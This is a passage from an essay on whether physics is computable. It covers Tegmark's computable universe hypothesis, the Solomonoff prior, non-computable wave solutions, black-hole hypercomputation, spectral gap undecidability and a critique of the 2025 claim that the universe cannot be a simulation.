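One of Tegmark's examples of a relation whose computation may not halt is "there are twin primes larger than *n*", where twin primes are two primes that differ by 2. A program can search for such a pair, but if only finitely many pairs exist, the search will never end for large enough *n*.

But the relation is computable. If there are infinitely many pairs, the answer is always yes. If there is a last pair, the answer is yes up to some number and no from there on. In either case, a simple program gives the right answers, and we just don't know which program it is. No program computes the relation "program *n* halts", but its answers are just as definite.

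The condition that computations are guaranteed to halt also depends on facts of this kind. We can adapt the earlier machine, which searches for a proof from ZF that 0 = 1, to take a number *n* and check only the *n*th possible text. The new machine loops forever if that text is such a proof, and otherwise prints 0. If ZF is consistent, the new machine halts on every input, but ZF cannot prove that it does. Anyone who says that the hypothesis picks out a definite collection of structures therefore assumes that there are facts about halting that we may be unable to establish.

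It is also unclear whether the hypothesis avoids incompleteness. Programs can add and multiply whole numbers, so arithmetic passes the test if only these functions and their combinations count. Gödel's undecidable statements would then still be about an allowed structure. If relations defined with "every" and "some" also count, as in the twin-prime example, arithmetic fails the test, and so does any structure that contains it. Tegmark seems willing to accept something like this. He notes John Barrow's suggestion that only structures complex enough for Gödel's theorem to apply can contain observers, and says that the computable universe hypothesis in a sense proposes the opposite.

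Tegmark admits that the restriction may look like a retreat, because it gives some structures a privileged status after all. It also raises a new version of Wheeler's question, which is why only computable structures are real. Tegmark guesses that the others are "fundamentally undefined", so the restriction excludes nothing that exists. This is hard to accept for the halting set, because Tegmark cites David Hilbert's view that mathematical existence is merely freedom from contradiction, and nobody has found a contradiction in the halting set.

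### The continuum

A more immediate difficulty, as Tegmark says, is that virtually all successful theories of physics violate the Computable Universe Hypothesis, because they use real numbers for quantities such as position and field strength. We cannot even give a typical real number to a program as input, because no finite text specifies it.

Keeping only the computable real numbers, such as π, does not solve the problem. A program can calculate two such numbers more and more accurately, but if they continue to agree, it may never determine whether they are equal. Equality is therefore not computable in Tegmark's strict sense. The Solomonoff prior is much more permissive because it needs only approximate calculation.

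Tegmark discusses two possible solutions. One is to use only algebraic numbers, such as the square root of 2, which are roots of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. Programs can add, multiply and compare these numbers exactly. But solving the equations of physics usually requires integration, and the integral of an algebraic function need not be algebraic. The integral of 1/*x*, for example, is a logarithm. The exponential function is missing as well, and Tegmark doesn't see how to formulate gauge invariance, a symmetry central to modern particle physics, without it.

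The alternative is to treat the continuum as an approximation to something discrete. Water seems continuous but consists of molecules, and physicists already replace continuous equations with grids when they calculate numerically. In 2007 Tegmark wrote that no measurement in physics had gone beyond about 15 significant digits, and that no experiment had depended on a true continuum or on nature computing something uncomputable. A discrete universe is therefore possible, but he called it "far from obvious" that a viable computable theory exists.

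### Running every program

Ten years before Tegmark's paper, Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, described a collection of universes that are literally running programs. He imagines a Great Programmer who runs all possible universes on one computer. "Possible" means computable, with time that advances in steps and states that a finite number of bits can describe. The computer spends every second step on the first program, every second remaining step on the next program, and so on. It doesn't have to finish one program before running another, so it eventually computes every moment of every computable universe.

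A very short program can do all this, whereas a program for one chosen universe is usually long, because there are far more possible histories than short programs. Similarly, a few lines of code can print every string of a million digits, but printing one particular random string takes about a million digits of code. A program for our universe's history alone would have to include any noise in that history, but the program that runs every computable universe produces all possible noise without extra instructions. Schmidhuber concludes that a theory on which all computable universes exist is simpler than one on which only ours exists.

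He also thinks that a fairly short program probably produces our own universe. Under a version of the Solomonoff prior, the shortest programs for a given history account for most of its probability, and our history has so far been regular enough for a fairly short program to have produced it. He hopes that this regularity will continue.

This line of thought suggests a sensible default of preferring computable theories until evidence counts against them. But Schmidhuber's argument compares only computable universes, because it measures simplicity by program length and a non-computable universe has no program. If we measured simplicity by the length of a definition instead, adding a box that answers every halting question might lengthen the description of our universe by only a few lines. The extra length would be a reason to think the box improbable, but not to give it probability zero.

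The physicist Roger Penrose suggested that physics must involve mathematics to which Gödel's theorems apply, because humans can prove theorems about undecidable statements. Tegmark replies that people in a computable universe can talk about the uncomputable without contradiction. Schmidhuber gives the example of Chaitin's number Ω, which is uncomputable but can still be the subject of proofs. Such proofs are therefore not evidence that anything in physics is non-computable.

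### A version based on measurement

*The Computable Universe Hypothesis* (Szudzik, 2012) formulates the idea in terms of what we can observe. Any laboratory reading has finitely many digits, so a whole number can encode it. Szudzik also encodes the states of a physical system as whole numbers. His model of a system is computable if one program can decide which numbers represent states and, for each observable quantity, another program can compute that quantity's value in any state. His version of the hypothesis is that the universe has such a model.

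This definition avoids a problem with an older criterion from the logician Georg Kreisel, which required every observable real number to be computable from the data. Suppose the Earth moves at a constant speed around a circle. Its angle after *t* years is 360 degrees times the fractional part of *t*. Near the end of a year, a program that receives better and better approximations of *t* may never determine whether the angle is just under 360 degrees or just over 0. The model therefore fails Kreisel's criterion, even though the orbit itself is not hard to compute.

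Szudzik divides the circle into ten arcs and extends them so that neighbouring arcs overlap by 7.2 degrees. Each state pairs a range of times with a range of angles. Around the end of a year, the angle reading is a single arc from 356.4 degrees through zero to 39.6. Smaller ranges give greater precision, and a model that includes arbitrarily small ones can describe continuous motion. Szudzik acknowledges that such a model assumes an instrument of unlimited precision, and that nobody knows whether such a measurement is possible.

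Under Szudzik's definition, the hypothesis would be false in a universe where a box answers every halting question correctly and observers can read both the questions and the answers. If this universe had a computable model, a program could search its states for one in which the box answers question *n*, and then read off the answer. That program would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so the universe has no computable model. The argument requires the box to answer infinitely many questions. A universe with finitely many states always satisfies the hypothesis, because a program can contain a complete table of them.

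### How much the lack of evidence supports

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define an agent's intelligence as its performance across computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Responding to critics, they accept that the universe may not be computable, but argue that a program could simulate the probabilities given by any law of standard physics to any accuracy, although some results about a wave equation cast doubt on this. They say that quantum theory and chaos can make calculations extremely difficult but not impossible in principle, and that no experiment has shown that a non-computable law must exist. If someone discovered a non-computable process, the definition could be rebuilt on a wider model of computation. Even without that change, they expect an agent that can handle many computable environments to do well, because computable physics would remain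 a very accurate approximation.

This is a reasonable case for an assumption that one can later revise. But a Bayesian reasoner who starts by giving non-computable worlds zero probability cannot raise that probability by learning. Someone would have to replace the prior.

Rathmanner and Hutter make the stronger claim that the computable measures include "essentially any conceivable natural environment". They support it with John von Neumann's remark that if you told him precisely what a machine could not do, he could always make a machine that would do it. They concede that the remark is not quite correct mathematically, and the halting problem is a counterexample.

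They also point out that adding non-computable environments to the Solomonoff prior would change nothing, because the prior would give them zero weight. But that zero weight follows from the decision to measure complexity by program length, so it can't be used to justify that decision. The zero weight also conflicts with the same paper's principles that we should consider any hypothesis that may be true, however unlikely, and that only logical truths and contradictions deserve a probability of one or zero.

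Lack of evidence can justify a low probability for non-computable physics, but how low depends on how likely we were to notice it. Suppose we start at 1% and think there was a 50% chance that we would have noticed non-computable physics by now if it existed. Finding nothing lowers our probability to about 0.5%. If the chance of noticing was only 10%, our probability falls only to about 0.9%. Tegmark's observation that no experiment has depended on nature computing something uncomputable suggests that the chance of noticing has been small. If so, the observation is only weak evidence for a computable universe, although it is usually cited in favour of one.

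The best reply for defenders of the Solomonoff prior is that the zero does little harm to its predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter show that if any computable predictor does well in an environment, the Solomonoff prior does too, even if the environment is not computable. This follows from dominance. We can score a forecast by its log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Taking logarithms in the dominance bound for a computable predictor ρ gives

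−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ρ(x) + K(ρ).

If the shortest program for ρ has 1,000 bits, the Solomonoff prior's total log loss is at most 1,000 bits higher than that of ρ, however long the sequence is. This bound holds whatever the source of the data. Someone who thinks nature is probably non-computable, but can only use ordinary programs to predict it, can therefore accept the prior as a standard for forecasting.

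This defence is strong, and it doesn't assume that nature is computable. But the guarantee covers only comparisons with computable predictors. It doesn't limit how much worse the prior might do than someone who correctly trusts a halting oracle, and it gives no reason to be certain that such an oracle cannot exist.

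## A wave equation and a spacetime that could exceed computation

Legg and Hutter's argument that a program could simulate any law of standard physics faces two well-known challenges, both based on equations that physicists accept. One uses the equation for ordinary waves, such as sound. The other uses general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which allows spacetimes where a machine runs forever while an observer waits an hour for the result.

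### What people can calculate and what nature can do

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. The original Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proposed that year, says that a Turing machine can compute anything such a person could calculate by following rules. Turing argued for this from assumptions about human limitations, such as that a person writes only one symbol at a time. According to *The Church-Turing Thesis*, an article by Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir, the logician Robin Gandy pointed out that this assumption fails for a machine that prints many symbols at once. We have even less reason to expect a wave or a black hole to have human limitations.

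The physical Church–Turing thesis is a claim about nature, and Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three versions of it in *Physical Computability Theses*. The modest version says that a Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing system computes. The bold version, which David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram proposed independently in 1985, says that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any required accuracy. The super-bold version also covers questions about a system's whole future, such as whether the solar system is stable. Such questions can be undecidable even if a program can simulate every step.

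Even specialists can mean different things by the Church–Turing thesis. Yuri Gurevich and Nachum Dershowitz derived the thesis from axioms about computation, and Peter Shor, who invented a famous quantum algorithm, objected that the axioms ignore quantum computers. *Basic interactive algorithms* (2025) responds that the axioms were for the original thesis, while Shor had the physical version in mind.

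Quantum computers do not refute the physical thesis either. Borsten and Kim (2026) note in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* that quantum computers can compute only what Turing machines can, although probably faster in some cases. They add that each physical theory has its own version of the thesis, and that some versions may be true and others false.

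An infinite sequence of truly random digits would refute the bold version, because no program can reproduce it. But a prior made of computable probabilities can still model coin tosses. A deterministic process that is non-computable would be a greater problem for such a prior.

### A wave that focuses on a non-computable number

The three-dimensional wave equation describes how a disturbance spreads through space:

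∂²u/∂t² = ∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² + ∂²u/∂z².

Here u is the wave's amplitude at a given place and time, and the units make the wave's speed 1. If the wave starts at rest with some shape f, the equation determines its amplitude at all later times. A function such as f is computable if some program can find its value to any requested accuracy, given good enough approximations to the position. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that f can be computable even though the later wave is not.

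The simplest case is a wave that looks the same in every direction, so that f depends only on the distance r from a centre. We can write it as q(r). Boche and Pohl (2022), in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability*, give the amplitude at the centre at time t as

u = q(t) + t · q′(t),

where q′ is the slope of q. The disturbance runs inwards from all sides and meets at the centre, where steep parts of the initial shape produce large amplitudes. If q is computable but its slope at r = 1 is not, the amplitude at the centre at time 1 is not computable either.

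To build such a shape, we run all programs side by side and let a(1), a(2), a(3), … be the numbers of those that halt, in the order in which they do. For the *i*th program to halt, we add a small wiggle to the shape around r = 1. The wiggle has height zero at r = 1 itself and slope 2^(−a(i)) there, and its height is never more than 2^(−a(i)−i). The halting programs might begin like this:

| Program | Order of halting | Greatest height of wiggle | Slope at r = 1 |
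|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1st | 1/32 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 2nd | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 7 | 3rd | 1/1,024 | 1/128 |
| 1 | 40th | 2^(−41) | 1/2 |

A program can compute the height of this shape because late wiggles are tiny. The first 20 wiggles give the height to within a millionth. But a late wiggle can have a large slope. The wiggle for program 1 is less than half a trillionth high, yet it adds 1/2 to the slope.

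The total slope at r = 1 is the sum of all the numbers 2^(−a(i)). The *n*th binary digit of this sum is 1 if program *n* halts and 0 if it does not, so the sum contains the whole halting sequence. Since q(1) is zero, the sum is also the amplitude at the centre at time 1.

The slope of the initial shape changes continuously, but its curvature has no upper limit near r = 1, where the wiggles become narrower and narrower. The example depends on this, because if the curvature never exceeded some bound M, a program could estimate the slope at r = 1 from the heights at r = 1 and r = 1 + h, with an error of at most Mh/2. The lack of smoothness also leaves u without second derivatives at some points. The equation contains these derivatives, so u solves it only in an extended sense, as a limit of smoother solutions.

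In this example, a program can compute the amplitude at every computable place and time except the exact centre at time 1. Pour-El and Ning Zhong published a stronger example in 1997, in which the initial data are computable but the wave is not computable near any point of a chosen region. According to *On Measurement and Computation* (2011), the initial data in the 1997 example are built from a sum of the same form.

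### Which waves count as close

Whether a wave is computable depends on what counts as a good approximation to it. Jeffrey Ketland (2000), in *Re: non-computable waves*, explains that Pour-El and Richards's result uses the uniform norm, under which the difference between two waves is the largest gap between their amplitudes. By this measure, the 40th wiggle grows by a factor of about a trillion on its way to the centre, and later wiggles grow more. Pour-El and Richards proved, roughly, that an evolution of this kind preserves computability if and only if there is a limit to how much it can magnify differences. If we measure differences by their energy instead, such a limit exists, and computable initial data always lead to a computable wave.

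Weihrauch and Zhong took this further in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable* and published a fuller treatment in 2002. They used a theory of programs that take in an endless stream of ever better approximations and output a similar stream. nLab's *computable physics* summarises their 2002 paper as arguing that this is the right notion of computability for physics. If the input describes the slopes of the initial wave as well as its heights, one program can predict the later amplitudes of every such wave. Pour-El and Richards's wave is not a counterexample, because no program can supply its slopes. The non-computable number was already in the initial data, but it was not accessible from the heights alone.

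Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, considers three ways someone might still try to use the wave to build a computer that surpasses Turing machines. The first is to prepare the initial wave exactly, but this would require getting infinitely many properties right. The second is to prepare a series of waves whose heights match those of the intended initial wave more and more closely, but the results at time 1 need not converge. The third is to make the slopes match more and more closely too. The results then approach the non-computable wave, but no program can compute which slopes the experimenter should prepare.

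A real detector also has some size, so it measures an average over a region. A program can compute the average amplitude at time 1 over any ball around the centre with a computable radius, so a computable hypothesis can predict what any one detector that averages over such a ball would show. As the ball shrinks, these averages approach the non-computable number, but no program can determine how small the ball must be for a given accuracy.

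This is a good answer to the claim that waves could solve the halting problem, but Pour-El and Richards's theorem is still true. Copeland and Shagrir quote the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky, who doubted that such a complicated initial wave would arise naturally and noted that physicists never measure more than a few decimal digits. Pitowsky nevertheless concluded that physical processes do not necessarily preserve computability. Boche and Pohl add that no program can reliably recognise the initial waves that lead to uncomputable amplitudes. If we multiply such a wave by a number λ between 0 and 1, the amplitude at the centre is computable only when λ is exactly zero, and no program can always distinguish zero from a tiny positive number.

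### An endless computation in the observer's past

Relativity raises a different possibility, because two people can experience different amounts of time between the same two meetings. In a 1987 lecture, Pitowsky imagined a mathematician who wants to know whether Fermat's last theorem, then unproved, is true. He travels in a satellite while his students, and then their students, check one case after another. With ever greater acceleration, the trip could take a finite time by his clock while their work continued forever. But he can learn that there is no counterexample only if the entire search is in his past at some moment, and the flat spacetime of special relativity has no such moment.

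Some curved spacetimes in general relativity contain a path along which a clock would tick for ever and an event that can receive signals from every point on that path. An observer can reach this event after a finite time on their own clock. These are called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, after David Malament and Mark Hogarth.

To find out whether a program halts, the observer writes down 0 and sends a computer along the endless path to run the program. If the program halts, the computer sends a signal and the observer changes the 0 to a 1. The number is correct when the observer reaches the special event. An observer who has received no signal by then knows that the program never halts, which ordinarily can't be established just by running a program and waiting. *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009) suggests using this method to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

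It is debatable whether this counts as computation. Copeland and Shagrir note that a classical algorithm has no step that comes after infinitely many others. The question matters for the modest thesis, which covers only computing systems, but not for a prior, which has to assign probabilities to whatever the observer writes down.

The most promising place for the experiment is a large, slowly rotating black hole, which has an outer horizon, which nothing can leave once inside, and an inner horizon further in. The computer stays outside while the observer falls through the outer horizon. By the time the observer reaches the inner horizon, every signal the computer will ever send has arrived. A non-rotating, uncharged black hole would not work because its tidal forces would tear the observer apart and the remains would fall into a singularity. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018)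 says that these forces are negligible in a slowly rotating black hole.

István Németi and his collaborators, who developed this proposal, believe the observer could survive and use the answer. Anyone who stayed outside could not use it, because the observer could not send it back through the outer horizon. One trip also settles only one halting question, or finitely many if the computer works through a list, so such trips would exceed what programs can do only if there were no limit to the number of questions they could answer.

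### Radiation, memory and instability

John Earman and John Norton pointed out in 1993 that signals could destroy the observer. Signals from an infinite period must arrive within a finite one, so they become increasingly compressed. This compression raises the frequency of light, and its energy increases without limit. Copeland and Shagrir list several papers by Németi and others that propose solutions. For instance, the computer could lower the frequency of its signal to compensate, but that would not protect the observer from starlight and other radiation that falls into the black hole.

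Infinite time helps only if the computer can also keep adding memory. With a fixed amount of memory, a computer has only finitely many possible states, so it must eventually halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. An ordinary program can detect both outcomes. Pitowsky objected that adding memory without limit requires infinite space. The computer can't keep fitting more memory into the same space, because the Bekenstein bound, an established limit in physics, restricts how much information a system of a given size and energy can hold. Németi and Gyula Dávid have also proposed a way around the memory problem, but unlimited memory is a demanding assumption about the universe.

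Borsten and Kim (2026) raise further objections from quantum theory. Black holes slowly evaporate by giving off Hawking radiation, so an ordinary one would disappear before the computer had run for an infinite time. Surrounding the black hole with radiation at its own temperature would keep it from shrinking, but the computer would have to survive that radiation. High-energy particles are extremely rare at a low temperature, but over an infinite time the computer would almost certainly be hit by one that destroyed it. The computer's expected lifetime grows exponentially with the energy of the collisions it can survive, but is always finite.

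The inner horizon may also be unstable. The observer can cross it in equations that describe a perfectly undisturbed black hole, but Borsten and Kim cite calculations in which small disturbances grow enormously there. They also appeal to a proposed principle of quantum gravity that would make the inner horizon a wall of fire. Roger Penrose had earlier conjectured that the past determines what happens everywhere in a realistic spacetime, an idea known as strong cosmic censorship. This would count against Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, since prediction from initial data always breaks down somewhere in them.

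Other Malament–Hogarth spacetimes have similar difficulties. In anti-de Sitter space, a universe with a negative cosmological constant, the computer can travel outwards forever while the observer stays in place. But the computer's path exposes it to a constant temperature, so it would eventually burn up. Our universe also appears to have a positive cosmological constant, so it probably isn't an anti-de Sitter space.

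From such cases, Borsten and Kim conclude that relativity can speed up a computation only by a limited factor. For an accelerating observer in flat spacetime, who feels heat because of the acceleration, the limit is

ln α ≤ πTτ,

where α is the speed-up, T is the highest temperature the observer can survive and τ is the time on the observer's clock, all in natural units. This limit is generous. At room temperature, one second would allow a speed-up of about e to the power of 10^14. But no finite speed-up, however large, solves the halting problem.

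These objections make a working black-hole computer very unlikely but don't prove it impossible. Borsten and Kim rely partly on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity, and they exclude observers who consist purely of information and can travel at the speed of light. For black holes, their limit applies to the average over a long series of trips, and a single fall could exceed it by any finite factor. Németi's group says that its proposal is "not in conflict with presently accepted scientific principles" and suggests that humans might build such a computer one day. But consistency with accepted principles is much weaker than evidence that the computer would work.

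### What the equations leave open

The wave equation and general relativity both permit non-computable behaviour if we take them as exact and allow any initial conditions. The obstacles come from other physical facts, such as the finite size of detectors or the heat near a black hole. No known physical process exhibits non-computable behaviour. In *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland and Shagrir write that there is "not a shred of evidence" against even the super-bold thesis in the actual universe, but that it would be premature to assert it. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) also treats all three versions of the thesis as unsettled, and reports that recent discussion has turned to whether anyone could ever confirm that a system can compute more than a Turing machine.

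The case against these machines depends on what physicists have learned about radiation, quantum theory and gravity. This evidence is a good reason to think such machines improbable, but it cannot justify a prior that rules them out, because a prior is chosen before seeing the evidence.

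## The spectral gap and the 2025 claim that physics is not algorithmic

Physicists have also found questions about ordinary-looking systems that no program can answer in general. In 2025 four physicists concluded from such results that nature is not algorithmic and that the universe cannot be a computer simulation. If they were right, the physical Church–Turing thesis would be false, and showing this would not require a black hole. But a system can follow a computable rule at every step even if no program can answer every question about its unlimited future.

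### A simple rule with an undecidable future

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, takes place on an infinite grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At each step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step. A row of three live cells therefore alternates for ever between a row and a column.

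A program can compute the state of any cell after any number of steps *t*, because that state depends only on the cells that were at most *t* squares away at the start. For 100 steps, those cells form a square of 201 by 201, or 40,401 cells. The whole infinite history of any finite starting pattern is therefore computable.

Yet no program can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever stop changing. Some patterns imitate Turing machines, and such a pattern can be designed to stop changing only if the machine halts. A program that answered the question for every pattern would therefore solve the halting problem. The difficulty is that "ever" covers infinitely many steps, whereas a program can easily check whether a pattern has stopped changing by step 1,000.

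Quanta Magazine distinguishes undecidability from chaos, in which small uncertainties about the present grow until prediction fails. In the Game of Life, we can know the starting pattern exactly, but the question of what it eventually does is still undecidable.

The Solomonoff prior would work well for someone living in such a world. The world's history is computable, so the prior includes a hypothesis that correctly predicts every step. An undecidable question about the future is therefore not enough to show that a prior built on programs is too narrow.

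### Gapped and gapless lattices

The best-known undecidable question in physics concerns the spectral gap of a quantum system, which is the difference between its lowest possible energy (the energy of its ground state) and its next-lowest. The gap determines much of a material's behaviour at low temperatures. For example, distant parts of a material have little influence on each other if there is a gap, and phase transitions occur when the gap vanishes.

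*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) considers a square lattice with L sites on each side. Every site has the same finite number of basic states, and neighbouring sites interact in the same way everywhere, so a few finite tables of numbers describe the whole lattice. The lattice is gapped if it has a single ground state and the gap stays above some fixed positive amount for all sufficiently large L. It is gapless if, as L grows without limit, the possible energies form a continuous range that starts at the ground state's energy.

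Cubitt and colleagues proved that no program can determine from every such description whether the lattice is gapped or gapless, even if we know in advance that it is one or the other. For each whole number *n*, they constructed a lattice that has a gap of at least 1 if a universal Turing machine halts on input *n*, and is gapless if the machine runs forever. A program that could classify all these lattices would solve the halting problem.

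### A computer in the ground state

A ground state does not change over time, but it can still encode a whole computation. Using an idea that goes back to the physicist Richard Feynman, one chooses the interactions so that the ground state is a quantum superposition of all the steps of the computation, each paired with a clock reading.

The input *n* has to come from the interactions, since there are infinitely many inputs but only a fixed number of basic states per site. Cubitt and colleagues put the binary digits of *n* into an angle that appears in the interactions. A quantum algorithm first reads these digits exactly and writes *n* on the tape, and then the universal machine starts.

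An energy penalty for halting can separate the two cases, but the lattice needs many copies of the computation, because in a single row of sites the penalty's effect on the ground state's energy shrinks towards zero as the row gets longer. Cubitt and colleagues arranged the copies using Raphael Robinson's square tiles, whose marked edges match only in a pattern that never repeats. The pattern contains squares with sides of 4, 16, 64 and every higher power of 4, and one edge of each square holds a copy of the computation. Mismatched tiles add energy, and the energies are chosen so that breaking the pattern to avoid the halting penalty never lowers the total.

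Suppose the machine needs an edge of 1,000 sites to halt. Squares with sides of 256 or less are too small, but every square with a side of 1,024 or more contains a copy that halts and adds a little energy. The number of these squares grows with the area of the lattice, so the total energy grows without limit. If the machine never halts, no square adds this energy.

The last step combines this computing lattice with an ordinary gapless one and gives every site one extra state. When all the sites are in the extra state, the total energy is zero. The table shows what happens as the lattice grows.

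| | Machine halts | Machine never halts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest energy of the computing part | Rises without limit | Stays at or below 0 |
| Energy with all sites in the extra state | 0 | 0 |
| Other energies of the combined lattice | All at least 1 | A continuous range from the ground state upwards |
| Result | Gapped | Gapless |

### Why the lattice has to be infinite

A program can calculate the energies of any finite lattice to any accuracy, because the energies come from a finite table of numbers. Nature's *Paradox at the heart of mathematics makes physics problem unanswerable* (2020) likewise notes that the computation for a finite piece of lattice always ends with a definite answer. The question becomes undecidable only because "gapped" refers to all sufficiently large lattices, just as "ever" refers to all future steps in the Game of Life.

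If the machine halts, small lattices still look gapless, and a gap of 1 suddenly appears at some larger size. No program can compute this size, or even an upper limit on it, for every *n*, because checking one lattice of that size would then settle whether the machine halts. Physicists often simulate larger and larger samples and extrapolate, but no method of extrapolation can work for every lattice.

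The theorem does not give us a physical system that computes more than programs can. A computation-based prior has a good hypothesis for any experiment on a finite sample. As the lattice grows, its ground state eventually has every site in the extra state if the machine halts, and no site in it otherwise. If someone could prepare an infinite lattice in this limiting state, they could answer a halting question by examining a single site. But they would need an infinite amount of material and a way to reach the lowest energy exactly. As with the non-computable wave, the obstacle is preparing the initial state.

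Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge that their lattices are highly artificial and that the number of states per site would be enormous. The lattices are also extremely sensitive to small changes in angle. Two inputs of the same length that differ only after the thousandth binary digit give angles at most about 2^(−1,000) apart, yet one lattice may be gapped and the other gapless. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extended the theorem to chains. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) reports that the undecidable behaviour of chains is unstable, which makes it less likely to matter for real materials.

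### From quantum gravity to "non-algorithmic understanding"

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) claim that the universe cannot be a simulation, and cite the spectral gap as part of their evidence. They assume that a theory of quantum gravity must explain how space and time arise. They treat such a theory as a formal system, with a precise language, a list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. They require the system to be consistent, include arithmetic and predict all physical phenomena.

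They then apply three theorems. Gödel's first theorem implies that some true sentences in the system's language have no proof in the system. Tarski's theorem implies that the system cannot define truth for its own language. They take from Chaitin's work the claim that every sentence above a certain complexity is undecidable in the system. They say that the unprovable truths correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.

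To reach these truths, Faizal and colleagues appeal to an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and Roger Penrose. Lucas and Penrose claimed that, for any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, a human mathematician can see that some sentence the system cannot prove is true, so human understanding is not algorithmic. Faizal and colleagues add a "truth predicate" to their theory, which marks as true a set of sentences that no program can fully list. They argue that nature contains this predicate, just as it contains the curved geometry of general relativity. They conclude that the universe is "definitely not a simulation" because a simulation runs an algorithm and would leave out whatever the predicate adds.

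### Whether unprovable truths make a system non-computable

Treating a physical theory as a formal system is reasonable, but proving theorems about a system is different from running it. We can write down axioms for the Game of Life, and if they are consistent and include arithmetic, some truths about the game can't be proved from them. For example, one could build a pattern that searches for a proof from ZF that 0 = 1 and stops changing only if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the pattern never stops changing, but ZF cannot prove this. A program can still compute every step by applying the rule to each cell, whether or not ZF is consistent.

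Gödel's unprovable sentence is the claim that no number has a certain property, and a program can check whether any given number has it. Even basic axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove the result of each check, but not the general claim. If a program can use a physical law to calculate the outcome of an experiment, a theory that includes the law and enough arithmetic can therefore prove that outcome. A black hole's microscopic state could be an exception only if no program could calculate it, so Faizal and colleagues need to show that none could. They do not derive the link between such states and Gödel's sentences.

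The 2025 paper also misapplies Chaitin's theorem, which is that a formal system cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity exceeds a certain limit. The system can still prove complex sentences. In fact it must, because it has infinitely many theorems and there are only finitely many sentences below any given level of complexity. For example, if *s* is a random number with a million digits, "*s* = *s*" is complex but trivial to prove.

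An unprovable property can still be decidable, as Shiraishi (2026) shows in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*. A lattice is frustration-free if some state minimises the energy of every interaction at once. Shiraishi proved that for any fixed number of states per site, there is a size such that a lattice that is frustration-free at that size is frustration-free at every size. A program with that size written into it can therefore decide the property for all these lattices by checking only that size.

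But Shiraishi also constructed a lattice that has the property if and only if ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice, is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, the lattice has the property but ZFC cannot prove it. ZFC proves that a sufficient size exists for lattices with that many states per site, but it cannot prove that any specific size is large enough. The required size grows with the number of states at least as fast as the Busy Beaver function. As with the twin primes, some program gives the right answers, but we have no proof of which one.

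The Lucas–Penrose argument doesn't fill the gap either. We can know that a system's Gödel sentence is true only if we know that the system is consistent. The system itself can prove that if it is consistent, the sentence is true, and a program could add the system's consistency as an axiom, as a person might. So it is unclear what human mathematicians can see that programs can't derive.

Faizal and colleagues are right that no list of axioms settles every question about physics, if we count questions about infinite lattices or the unlimited future. But simulating a system doesn't require proving every truth about it. No list of axioms settles every such question about the Game of Life either, and it is easy to simulate.

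Truly non-computable physics would rule out simulation by an ordinary computer, but not every simulation, because a universe with different laws might contain a halting oracle. A critic in the discussion thread *Universe can't be a simulation* (2025) similarly asked why a universe that simulates ours would need the same axioms.

### Headlines and replies

The university's press release, *UBCO study debunks the idea that the universe is a computer simulation* (UBC Okanagan News, 2025), said that the research had "mathematically proven" a simulation to be impossible. Daily Hive's *No red pill* (2025) repeated the claim that it was "strictly impossible", and Toohey (2025) wrote for Boing Boing under the headline *Mathematicians say they've proven the universe can't be a simulation*. The paper itself is just as certain, calling the simulation hypothesis "logically impossible". It Relies on proven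 theorems by Gödel, Tarski and Chaitin, but its step from them to physics is unproven.

In the independent preprint *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) used the Game of Life to argue that undecidability limits what we can prove about a system without limiting what the system can do. The commenter djbinder had made the same objection in the discussion thread that November.

The journal that published the paper also published a favourable letter, Khan's *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything* (2026). Khan, who had written a paper with Faizal and Shabir, asked Faizal and colleagues to make clear that "non-algorithmic understanding" belongs to nature and does not depend on human minds. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) agreed in a published reply. They said their claim is about reality and so avoids a common objection to Lucas and Penrose,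 that human reasoning may be inconsistent. They argued that reality cannot be inconsistent and so must contain non-algorithmic truths.

The reply does not mention Redden or the Game of Life, and its argument has the same problem as the original. The collection of all truths about the Game of Life is consistent, and no program can list it. If that made a world non-algorithmic, the Game of Life would be non-algorithmic too, but a program can compute every step of it without using the full collection of truths.

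Redden is right that Faizal and colleagues would need evidence of a physical process that exceeds what programs can do. But he also says the Church–Turing thesis is why nobody has shown that such a process is physically realisable. The original thesis does not restrict physical processes. The physical version does, but whether it is true is the question at issue, so using it to support his claim would be circular. The failure of the 2025 argument therefore gives us no reason to raise our probability that physics is non-computable or to set it to zero.

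## A black box that claims to solve the halting problem

Nobody has found a physical process that solves the halting problem, but we can still ask what a reasoner should conclude if one turned up. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who ran a mailing list about theories on which many universes exist, raised this question in *is induction unformalizable?* (2005). He imagined that an advanced alien civilisation contacts Earth and reports that some fundamental laws of physics are not computable. The aliens sell sealed boxes that supposedly work as halting oracles and answer one question an hour. They give us a free sample, but nobody may look inside.

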